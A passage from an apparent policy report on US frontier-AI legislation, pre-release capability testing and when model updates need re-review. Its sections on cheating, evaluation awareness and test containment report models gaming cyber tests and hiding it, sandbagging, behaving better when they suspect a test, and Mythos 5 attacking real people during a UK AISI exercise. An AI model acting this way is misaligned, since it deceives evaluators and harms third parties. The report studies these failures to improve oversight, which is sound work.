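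Fathom, an advocacy group for private verification, welcomes the bill as the start of a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". The bill would make a verifier immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. A verifier could lose its licence for a bad assessment, but that might not deter one whose main customers wanted easy approval.

### Political abuse, false alarms and delay

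An official with the power to block dangerous models can also use it for political reasons. Sexton admits that giving CAISI this power would make it easier for a White House to interfere, as happened with Fable 5. Supporters can reply that the government already uses such a power without a law to limit it, as the Center for American Progress complains.

A law would improve matters only if it replaced the informal power instead of adding to it. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the rule would not apply if officials gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, so the government could use export controls again, as it did in June.

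False alarms are likely because a test can show that a model did something worrying without showing that it adds much to what criminals can already do. Anthropic made that argument about Amazon's report on Fable 5. Supporters of a blocking power answer that restrictions should be short and that developers should have a quick way to challenge them. The FRONTIER Act shows how this might work:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, usually after giving the developer a chance to respond or fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
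2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order lasting 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

These protections are better than anything Anthropic had in June, but they would work more slowly than they appear to. The Secretary, or someone the Secretary chooses, would hear the challenge to the Secretary's own order. Unless the developer claimed a constitutional violation, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Under this bill, the government could therefore suspend a model for 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, and lift the suspension before a judge considered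 the evidence. Anthropic's suggestion that the agency sue first would protect developers better, with an exception for emergencies.

A blocking power would sometimes be worth these drawbacks. A developer can lose weeks of sales to a false alarm, but a missed biological danger could kill many people. The argument for blocking is weaker when the danger is a hacking ability that several other models already have, because attackers could use those models instead.

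Delay is a problem mainly for proposals that require approval before release. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. OpenAI's proposal avoids long delays by letting a developer release a model after a missed deadline. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act avoid them by not requiring an outside evaluator to approve each model first. A deadline matters most for Third Way's proposal, which requires a decision before release, but its memo doesn't include one.

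### Where Congress stands

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

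Senate negotiators were considering a stronger draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed another framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

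In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as still in committee while members discussed plans for the Congress that convenes in January. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before then.

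## Whether a few weeks of testing can reveal dangerous capabilities

Within a few weeks, testers can learn a good deal about a model's dangerous capabilities in computer security. They learn less about those in biology and chemistry, because the most informative experiments need laboratories, volunteers and several months. Congress could set a deadline for government tests, as OpenAI proposes, or let officials block a model, as Anthropic proposes, but neither measure would help much if testers can't recognise a dangerous model in the time they have.

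Testers rely on five main methods. Neither government publishes a timetable for them, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Method | What the tester does | What software can do | Approximate time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated security challenges | Gives the model one flawed program or system to break into | Almost everything | Days |
| Simulated networks | Directs the model to take over a chain of connected computers | Run and score the attacks, though people still check the transcripts | One to two weeks |
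| Search for unknown flaws | Points the model at real software | Search, and confirm some of the findings | Weeks or months |
| Expert question sets | Asks about dangerous work in biology or chemistry | Ask the questions and do most of the marking | Days, once experts have written the questions |
| Uplift trials | Compares people who have the model with people who don't | Very little | Months |

Two American publications give an idea of how long testing takes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after the release of the model, which is Chinese and open-weight. It covers nine sets of capability tasks and tests of the model's safeguards. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took a week but used only a few cyber tests.

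### Isolated security challenges

An isolated challenge tests one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. The model either retrieves the hidden flag or fails, so software can mark the attempts and testers can run hundreds at once. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview five attempts at each of its harder tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

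Other challenges start from a known flaw and measure how much an attacker could do with it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript software. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. Software checks which of 16 abilities the attack achieves, from crashing the program to running any command.

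When CAISI ran this test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. But on CTF-Archive, CAISI's collection of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. A government that had run only one of the two tests could have misjudged which model was more dangerous.

A percentage can also hide the result that matters most. In the joint assessment that NIST published in July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but didn't gain full control of the target with any of the 41 flaws. The strongest American models gained full control with 20 of them, on average.

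CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in school exams, to compare models that have taken different tests. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model on one scale, where a 400-point rise in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Such a rise would take a model from a 50% chance of solving a task to about 91%.

### Simulated networks

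An attacker who wants a company's data usually has to get through several computers, so UK AISI also tests models on whole networks that it builds. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

A month later, according to a UK AISI statement that Shah quotes, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also took over Cooling Tower, a network for testing attacks on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in that network's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

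Ten attempts can miss a dangerous capability. If a model can break into a computer system one time in ten on average, a tester who runs it ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who could afford a hundred attempts would almost certainly get in. Extra attempts cost testers money but add little time, because they can be run in parallel.

The test networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, because they have no active defenders and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The finding still matters for the many clinics and town councils with little defence, but it is weaker evidence of the risk to a large bank. The institute planned to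 add monitoring and live responses to its simulations, but the network it used to test Kimi K3 in July still had no active defenders.

### Searching for flaws that nobody knows about

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. This ability is harder to test than the ability to attack a prepared target, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, describes one approach, in which a model does open-ended research on real targets as well as smaller tasks and staged attacks.

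Epoch AI, a research group, examined the two parts of Anthropic's claim separately in its June review. It combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, but CAISI's ExploitBench scores also put Mythos Preview well ahead.

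Sceptics had thought the two models were about equal. Epoch AI traced that view partly to tests of an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, so the difference became clear only after researchers released harder ones.

The evidence on *finding* flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI knew of no public test of this skill that still challenged the best models, so it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

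A test of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, supports that suspicion. Its maintainers had already run several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

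A government could get a better answer before release by having an old model and a new one search the same software for flaws on the same budget. Computers could do most of the searching, but people would still have to confirm many of the results, and the maintainers would need time to repair the flaws before anyone published the details.

### Questions and trials in biology and chemistry

Written questions are the fastest biological tests. GPQA Diamond, a public set, contains graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. In CAISI's comparison, all five models scored between 90% and 96%. The margin of error is about two points, so the set can hardly distinguish GLM-5.2 from Mythos Preview, although their hacking skills differ greatly.

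CAISI also uses a private set of questions about sensitive biology to measure whether a model answers and how much detail it gives. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. This shows that its refusals are weaker, but not that it would be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, because the test doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

UK AISI has a longer record to compare new models with. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology. UK AISI has also begun to test computational biology. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection. Testers can run experiments like this almost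 as quickly as a hacking challenge.

A model may describe a laboratory procedure correctly to a novice who then contaminates the sample or fails to notice that an early step has gone wrong. An uplift trial can measure whether the model helps with such problems, but it needs many people. If 10% of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with web search, testers need about 200 people in each group to detect a rise to 20% among those who also have a model, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Few institutions could recruit, train and supervise 400 beginners within a 30-day review, even if the task took only a week.

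American guidance on these trials also lags behind guidance on automated tests. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft until March 31, 2026. NIST's equivalent for uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, appeared on November 24, 2026, and is open for comment until February 2027.

Governments can run uplift trials between releases and use the results to interpret cheaper tests, as UK AISI does. But those results will describe an older model. If that model clearly helped novices, officials should expect a stronger successor to help them at least as much, but if it didn't, they still won't know whether the successor would.

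### Why a low score may be too low

A capability score depends on how much computing time the tester allows. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the 32-step network when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the AI Security Institute expected it to do better with more. Even at that limit, ten attempts can use a billion tokens. The institute later found that raising such limits also changes how fast frontier models as a whole appear to improve. A government can pay for more tokens, but a wealthy attacker can spend longer on a single target than any review lasts.

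Small details of the set-up can also change a model's score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer that mostly just specified the layout of the answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. A hacking test involves many more choices, including which tools to supply and what to do when the model gives up. The government's testers will have tried only a few options by the time a model is public and thousands of people can look for better ones.

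Refusals can hide ability as well. For its capability tests, CAISI had the outer filters on the American models switched off, but it didn't test any model with its trained refusals removed. A model that declined part of a task would therefore have scored below its real ability. This is a particular weakness in tests of open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals themselves.

Testers may also be working with an unfinished model, such as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, or with filters that the developer will change before release. Even when the model is final, the results of a safeguard test depend on how the requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks without a stated malicious purpose. Testers with time for only the first set would have judged its safeguards fairly good.

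### Tests that become too easy

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In February, the institute revised that to 4.7 months. If a test's longest tasks are four times as long as today's models can manage, models would be able to complete them in 16 months at the older rate, or a little over nine at the newer one.

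The 32-step network is becoming outdated as a test about that quickly. NIST reported that by July, four publicly released closed models had taken it over, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 took it over once. The network can still show whether weaker models are catching up, but it will soon reveal little about the strongest ones.

Harder tests exist. In one of Irregular's tests, which covers complete attacks and is part of Epoch AI's index, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. But a new test can have faults. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in one popular set, CyberGym, describe the flaw too vaguely to identify which one to attack. Testers have to find such mistakes before they can interpret a score, so it is better to start writing the test before a month-long review begins.

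### When models cheat

Most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is, but cheating can make it look stronger, for example if the model finds the answer online or gets it from the testing software. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating and regards the resulting figures as minimums because the search probably missed some cases.

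When asked afterwards, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. People at the institute therefore review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. This slows the work, but skipping it can do more harm. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

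A deadline makes testers more tempted to trust the automatic score. Software can run a thousand attempts overnight, but a specialist may need much of a day to decide whether one surprising success was real. UK AISI has released a tool called Transect that may speed up this review.

### Models that suspect a test

Many models now recognise that they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. An alignment test examines how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it respects limits when breaking them would help it finish a task. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

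The 96% figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because testers would also need to know how often it suspects it is being tested during ordinary work. The figure also doesn't mean that the model was certain or that it changed its behaviour each time.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to measure the effect on behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 was given an opportunity to cheat and did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the post calls it very tentative.

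Anthropic's own figures suggest that models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. Its researchers looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that this awareness had influenced a real choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

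Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem. The tester openly tells the model to break into a system, and a model that lacks the skill can't acquire it by realising that the system is fake. If it succeeds without cheating, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes sandbagging from cases where a model acts safer or more cooperative than it is.

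Some evidence suggests that sandbagging is possible. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from December 2025, notes that frontier models can lower their performance to resemble weaker systems. OpenAI's monitors also failed to catch Astra when the company pushed it to underperform. Neither result shows that a model has hidden a dangerous skill from a government on its own initiative. Testers can check for sandbagging by looking for inconsistent results or, if the developer allows it, by training the model further to draw out more ability.

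The written reasoning that testers use to investigate a suspicious failure may also become less helpful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### Keeping the model inside the test

A model that mistakes the real world for a simulation can be dangerous. In the UK AISI incident of summer 2026, Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's agents also reached a real company, Hugging Face, during a test.

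In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the British test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided that its targets weren't real people, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation.

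Testers can't rely on instructions to keep such a model under control. They need isolated computers, close monitoring and a quick way to stop a run. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. In the United States, NIST has published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation.

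Testing a model on an isolated network can make the results less accurate. Criminals have internet access, and a model that can't look up a manual or download a tool may do worse in the test than it would for them. Testers can copy useful material onto the closed network, but they have to guess what the model will need. Building a secure site takes longer than most reviews, so a government needs to have one ready before a review begins.

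### What testers can know by release day

Testers who have a secure site and working access to a model can learn within about a week whether it solves security tasks that earlier models failed, and whether known jailbreaks still get past its safeguards. A strong result in hacking is enough to justify warning hospitals and banks once someone has read the transcripts, because further testing may show that the model is more capable but won't show that it lacks the ability.

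In three to six weeks, testers can give the model more computing time, try other tools and compare its ability to find unknown software flaws with an older model's. Specialists can check the accuracy of its answers about biology and look for new jailbreaks, but they may not finish in that time. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 lasted about three months. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are probably enough for a good estimate of hacking ability, but barely enough for a thorough attack on the safeguards.

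Low scores after a month of testing are weaker evidence than high scores, because they show only that one team didn't get the model to do something dangerous with the time, tools and money it had. Testers might reduce that doubt by using larger budgets and better-defended networks, but they can't test the model with software that nobody has written yet, and they can't be sure it will behave the same way when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

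How much a model helps people do laboratory work is the hardest thing to measure before release. A proper trial would take longer than any review period now offered, and the developer would probably have a newer model by the time it ended. Officials will have to assess the biological weapons risk using written answers, expert judgement and trials of older models.

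## When a new version needs a new review

A test result describes one version of a model, and developers keep releasing new versions. Between June 9 and November 17, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new or updated models on at least eleven dates, an average of one every 16 days. No government could spend a month testing each one. A government that tests only the few that look important has to decide which old results still apply to the rest.

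A full review is the complete set of tests that a government gives a major new model. A short review is a smaller set that checks what has changed since the last full review. The reference version is the last one to receive a full review, and testers compare later versions with it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a rule for choosing between a full review and a short one.

### Which results go out of date

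Different changes invalidate different tests, so a short review doesn't have to repeat everything.

| Change | What can become more dangerous | Results that go out of date | Results that mostly still hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New base model | Any ability, and any weakness in refusals | All of them | None |
| Further training | Abilities the training aimed at, and sometimes others | Capability tests in related fields, and all tests of trained refusals | Tests of outer filters the developer hasn't changed |
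| Distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) | A cheap model may gain much of the larger one's ability without its refusals | Safeguard tests, and the smaller model's earlier capability scores | The larger model's scores, as a rough ceiling |
| New tools or more computing time per task | Anything that requires action, above all hacking | Network attacks, searches for software flaws, hijacking tests | Question sets that the model answers without tools |
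| Weaker safeguards | How much of the model's ability a user can reach | Safeguard tests | Capability tests |
| Wider access | The number and kind of people who might misuse the model | The judgement of risk that officials based on the tests | Capability and safeguard scores |

Further training is hard to judge from outside because it can change behaviour that the developer wasn't trying to change. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of that model, which the group tested with OpenAI's outer biological filters switched off. The variant's biology scores were close to those of GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship. But it refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

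A smaller model can also match a larger one in the same family in one field and fall well behind in another, so testers may be wrong to assume it is weaker at everything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that model's August update, compares Sol with the smaller Luna. Luna failed five of 13 simulated network attacks, while Sol failed two of 12. But Luna scored higher than Sol, at 83%, on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, though OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on that test.

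A developer can create a new product without a new model by giving an existing model new tools. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that reads a user's email all day processes much more text from strangers than a chatbot does. Earlier tests of Astra's knowledge would still apply to the agent, but a test of whether the chatbot could be hijacked would not.

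A lower price can widen access to a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new models were cheaper than the 5.1 versions and up to 30% faster, and that the company had expanded the programmes through which outside organisations can apply for Mythos. An attacker who can afford more attempts is more likely to succeed, so a price cut can increase risk even if every test score stays the same.

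### What the current rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on repeat assessments. In July 2025 the European Commission published the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires the developer of a very capable model to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, serious incidents and better testing methods. If the developer deliberately changes the model in such a way, it must complete the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with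 some exceptions.

The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, generally one that has been through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, create no materially different way for serious harm to happen, and have no known difference in design or safeguards likely to raise the risk. The developer then doesn't need to provide six-monthly updates or use independent outside evaluators. This comparison is close to a short review, but the developer performs it and may disregard "minor increases" in capability that it thinks don't materially raise the risk. The Code doesn't say how large a minor increase can be.

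California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In these reports, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to qualify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's general approach as trusting companies to design their risk practices while giving government bodies the means to check them. For updates, the state can check whether a company followed its own definition, but a company that sets a high bar for what counts as a substantial modification will have less to report.

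The companies' safety frameworks also rely on judgement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers each new frontier model, and any minor update or distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. This is somewhat circular, because someone has to test an update to discover that it is unexpectedly capable. The framework also covers changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promises to regularly test its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability.

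Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied on periodic reports covering the risk from the company's models as a group. When a new model arrives between reports, the company describes how that model changes the previous assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the policy itself since the last report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A government that relied on such a policy would have to track changes to the policy as well as to the models.

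All three companies once used numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed new tests. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for them whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of the same year set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of further improvements. Their later frameworks gave the companies more discretion. This helps when a number is a poor measure of danger, but it makes it harder for an outsider to prove that a company should have tested and didn't.

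### What a single trigger would miss

Training compute is a useful trigger for review because it helps identify a new base model and auditors can check it against a developer's records. But they can't use it to establish that an update is harmless. Switching off a filter or connecting a model to email uses no training compute, and a little training can do a lot of damage. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

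Requiring a new review every six months would have missed recent upgrades. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so if a government had fully reviewed Fable 5, both later versions would have come out before the next review was due. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. But a time limit would still help when the model hasn't changed and outsiders have found new jailbreaks or written better software for running it.

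Benchmark gains are the most useful of these triggers because they measure ability directly. But a trigger based only on greater biological ability would not have prompted a review of the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that SecureBio tested, even though that variant had almost stopped refusing on one task. A benchmark also stops working when models reach its maximum score. GPT-5.6 Sol's August version scored 97% on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, which leaves later models almost no room to improve.

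Version numbers are the least reliable trigger because the developer chooses them. In August OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, a new one in ChatGPT and July's in its programming product, Codex, so it had to distinguish them by month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October 7, covers another update that kept its old number. Less than three weeks later GPT-6.1 Terra did get a new number, but OpenAI documented it in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card. A government could identify versions better with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters a single weight. It would need a second fingerprint for the filters and tools.

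OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing leaves the thresholds for re-evaluation to Congress, but says that federal agencies should assess a system in its deployed form, including its safeguards, before they use it. If Congress applied that principle to updates, a change to a filter or tool could require new tests even if the model's weights stayed the same.

### Lessons from medical devices

The FDA has long had to decide which modified drugs and medical devices need a new review. Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market after the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called a predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so a device can descend from a long line of products that each differed a little from the last.

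Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such line in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. It led to the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that its maker, DePuy, recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. They found 95 earlier devices in the line, going back more than five decades. These comparisons had allowed DePuy to sell a new combination of parts without a clinical trial to show that it was safe.

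The FDA has a better rule for makers that modify their own devices. The agency tells them to compare the modified device with the version it last cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all the changes since then. A maker can't avoid a review by dividing a large change into small ones. An AI rule could work the same way, with the reference version in place of the last cleared device.

Congress added another tool in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. A maker applying for approval can describe the changes it expects to make, the tests it will run on each, and the results that would be acceptable. If the FDA agrees, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans could get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided its error rate stayed below a fixed limit. The law also requires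 a later device to use the version from before these planned changes as its predicate, which stops small changes from building up unnoticed.

An AI developer could agree on a similar plan during a full review. It might cover stricter filters, a higher limit on document length, and a list of approved tools. Improvements in programming would be harder to cover. A medical device has a specific intended use, but a frontier model that gets better at programming may also get better at breaking into computers. The plan would work best for changes to the product around the model and for retraining with a narrow purpose that testers can check.

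### Lessons from the 737 MAX

The FAA, the aviation regulator that inspired Anthropic's proposal for a power to block models, also has a rule about accumulated changes. When it decides whether a new aircraft design differs significantly from a certified one, it considers the latest change together with earlier relevant ones. A significant change generally has to meet current safety standards instead of those that applied to the original design.

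That rule didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which could push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move part of the tail by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about this change. MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

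An international group of regulators concluded in 2019 that the process for approving changed aircraft didn't adequately examine how each change affected the whole aircraft. AI testers could make the same mistake if they assess a new tool, a new filter and a retrained model separately. For example, a retrained model might write in a style that the old filter doesn't recognise, even though each had passed its own test.

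Testers also need to know about changes that a developer makes during testing. OpenAI ran its August cyber tests on "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.6 and stated that it had added no new training designed to improve hacking before release. That assurance is useful, but general programming training might also improve hacking. A quick comparison of the tested checkpoint and the released model would be safer.

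### How a short review could work

A workable short review would take about a week and could follow these steps:

1. **Day 0:** The developer provides the new version, a list of all changes since the reference version, and fingerprints of both. It also keeps the reference version available, even if customers can no longer use it.
2. **Days 1–3:** Software gives both versions the same hacking challenges, biology questions, forbidden requests and known jailbreaks, with the same tools and computing limits.
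3. **Days 3–5:** Testers compare the results with margins that they set during the last full review. Specialists read the transcripts behind any surprising score.
4. **Days 4–7:** Testers run extra checks on whatever the developer changed. A model with a new email tool, for example, would get a hijacking test.
5. **Day 7:** The new version passes, or testers begin a full review.

Testers would go straight to a full review for a new base model, or for a version whose ability scores rose or safeguard scores fell by more than a set margin. They would also do one if the last full review was more than, say, six months old, or if the reference version had scored so close to the maximum that an improvement wouldn't show. This last condition would force testers to replace easy benchmarks, a task they might otherwise put off.

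Testers have to run the reference version again because old scores may not be comparable. OpenAI warns that its rules, automatic graders and question sets change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare new results with those in earlier system cards. A tester who used better software only on the new version would mistake an improvement in the test for an improvement in the model.

OpenAI skipped some of its own tests on the August update to save time. It left out tests of AI self-improvement because the new Sol had performed much like the July version on several general tests. It also left out one of three tests for Critical biological ability, in which a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package their contents. Sol had already scored below the thresholds on the other two, and OpenAI decides by majority, so the third couldn't change the outcome.

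The reasoning was sound for that decision, but it left no score for August's Sol on the skipped test. July's Sol had scored 0.529 on that test, against a threshold of 0.600. On the tests OpenAI did run, August's Sol scored 5.3% against a threshold of 30%, and 12.6% against 90%. OpenAI had therefore skipped the test on which the previous version came closest to the threshold. A government's short review should prioritize such tests, because a small gain there could matter more than a large one elsewhere.

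Which earlier model to compare a new version against also depends on the question. OpenAI compared August's Sol with July's on dangerous abilities, but with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing in ChatGPT, on everyday safety. This was sensible because testers need to know whether the technology has become more dangerous, but users are affected by changes in the product. The everyday safety comparison found a problem in simulated conversations about self-harm, where the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, although OpenAI saw no such decline in its trials with real users.

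Sometimes it is best to compare a new version with a stronger model instead of an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its argument partly on the fact that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison with the company's larger models. This can save a lot of work, but a smaller model that is not more capable overall may still be better in a particular field, as Luna's laboratory score suggests. The comparison also works only for capability, because Fable's stronger filters would not protect anyone from a less capable model with weaker ones.

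### How small gains add up

Suppose testers require a full review only when an update raises a model's hacking score by at least 10% over the previous version. A developer then releases six updates, each scoring 8% higher than the last. None needs a full review, but the final version scores about 59% higher than the original (1.08⁶ ≈ 1.59). If the original could complete 30 of 100 tasks, the final version could complete about 48.

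A developer could avoid a review without trying to. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is growth of about 8% every 16 days. A company that released an update every two weeks could keep up with the industry's progress without any single update being a 10% jump.

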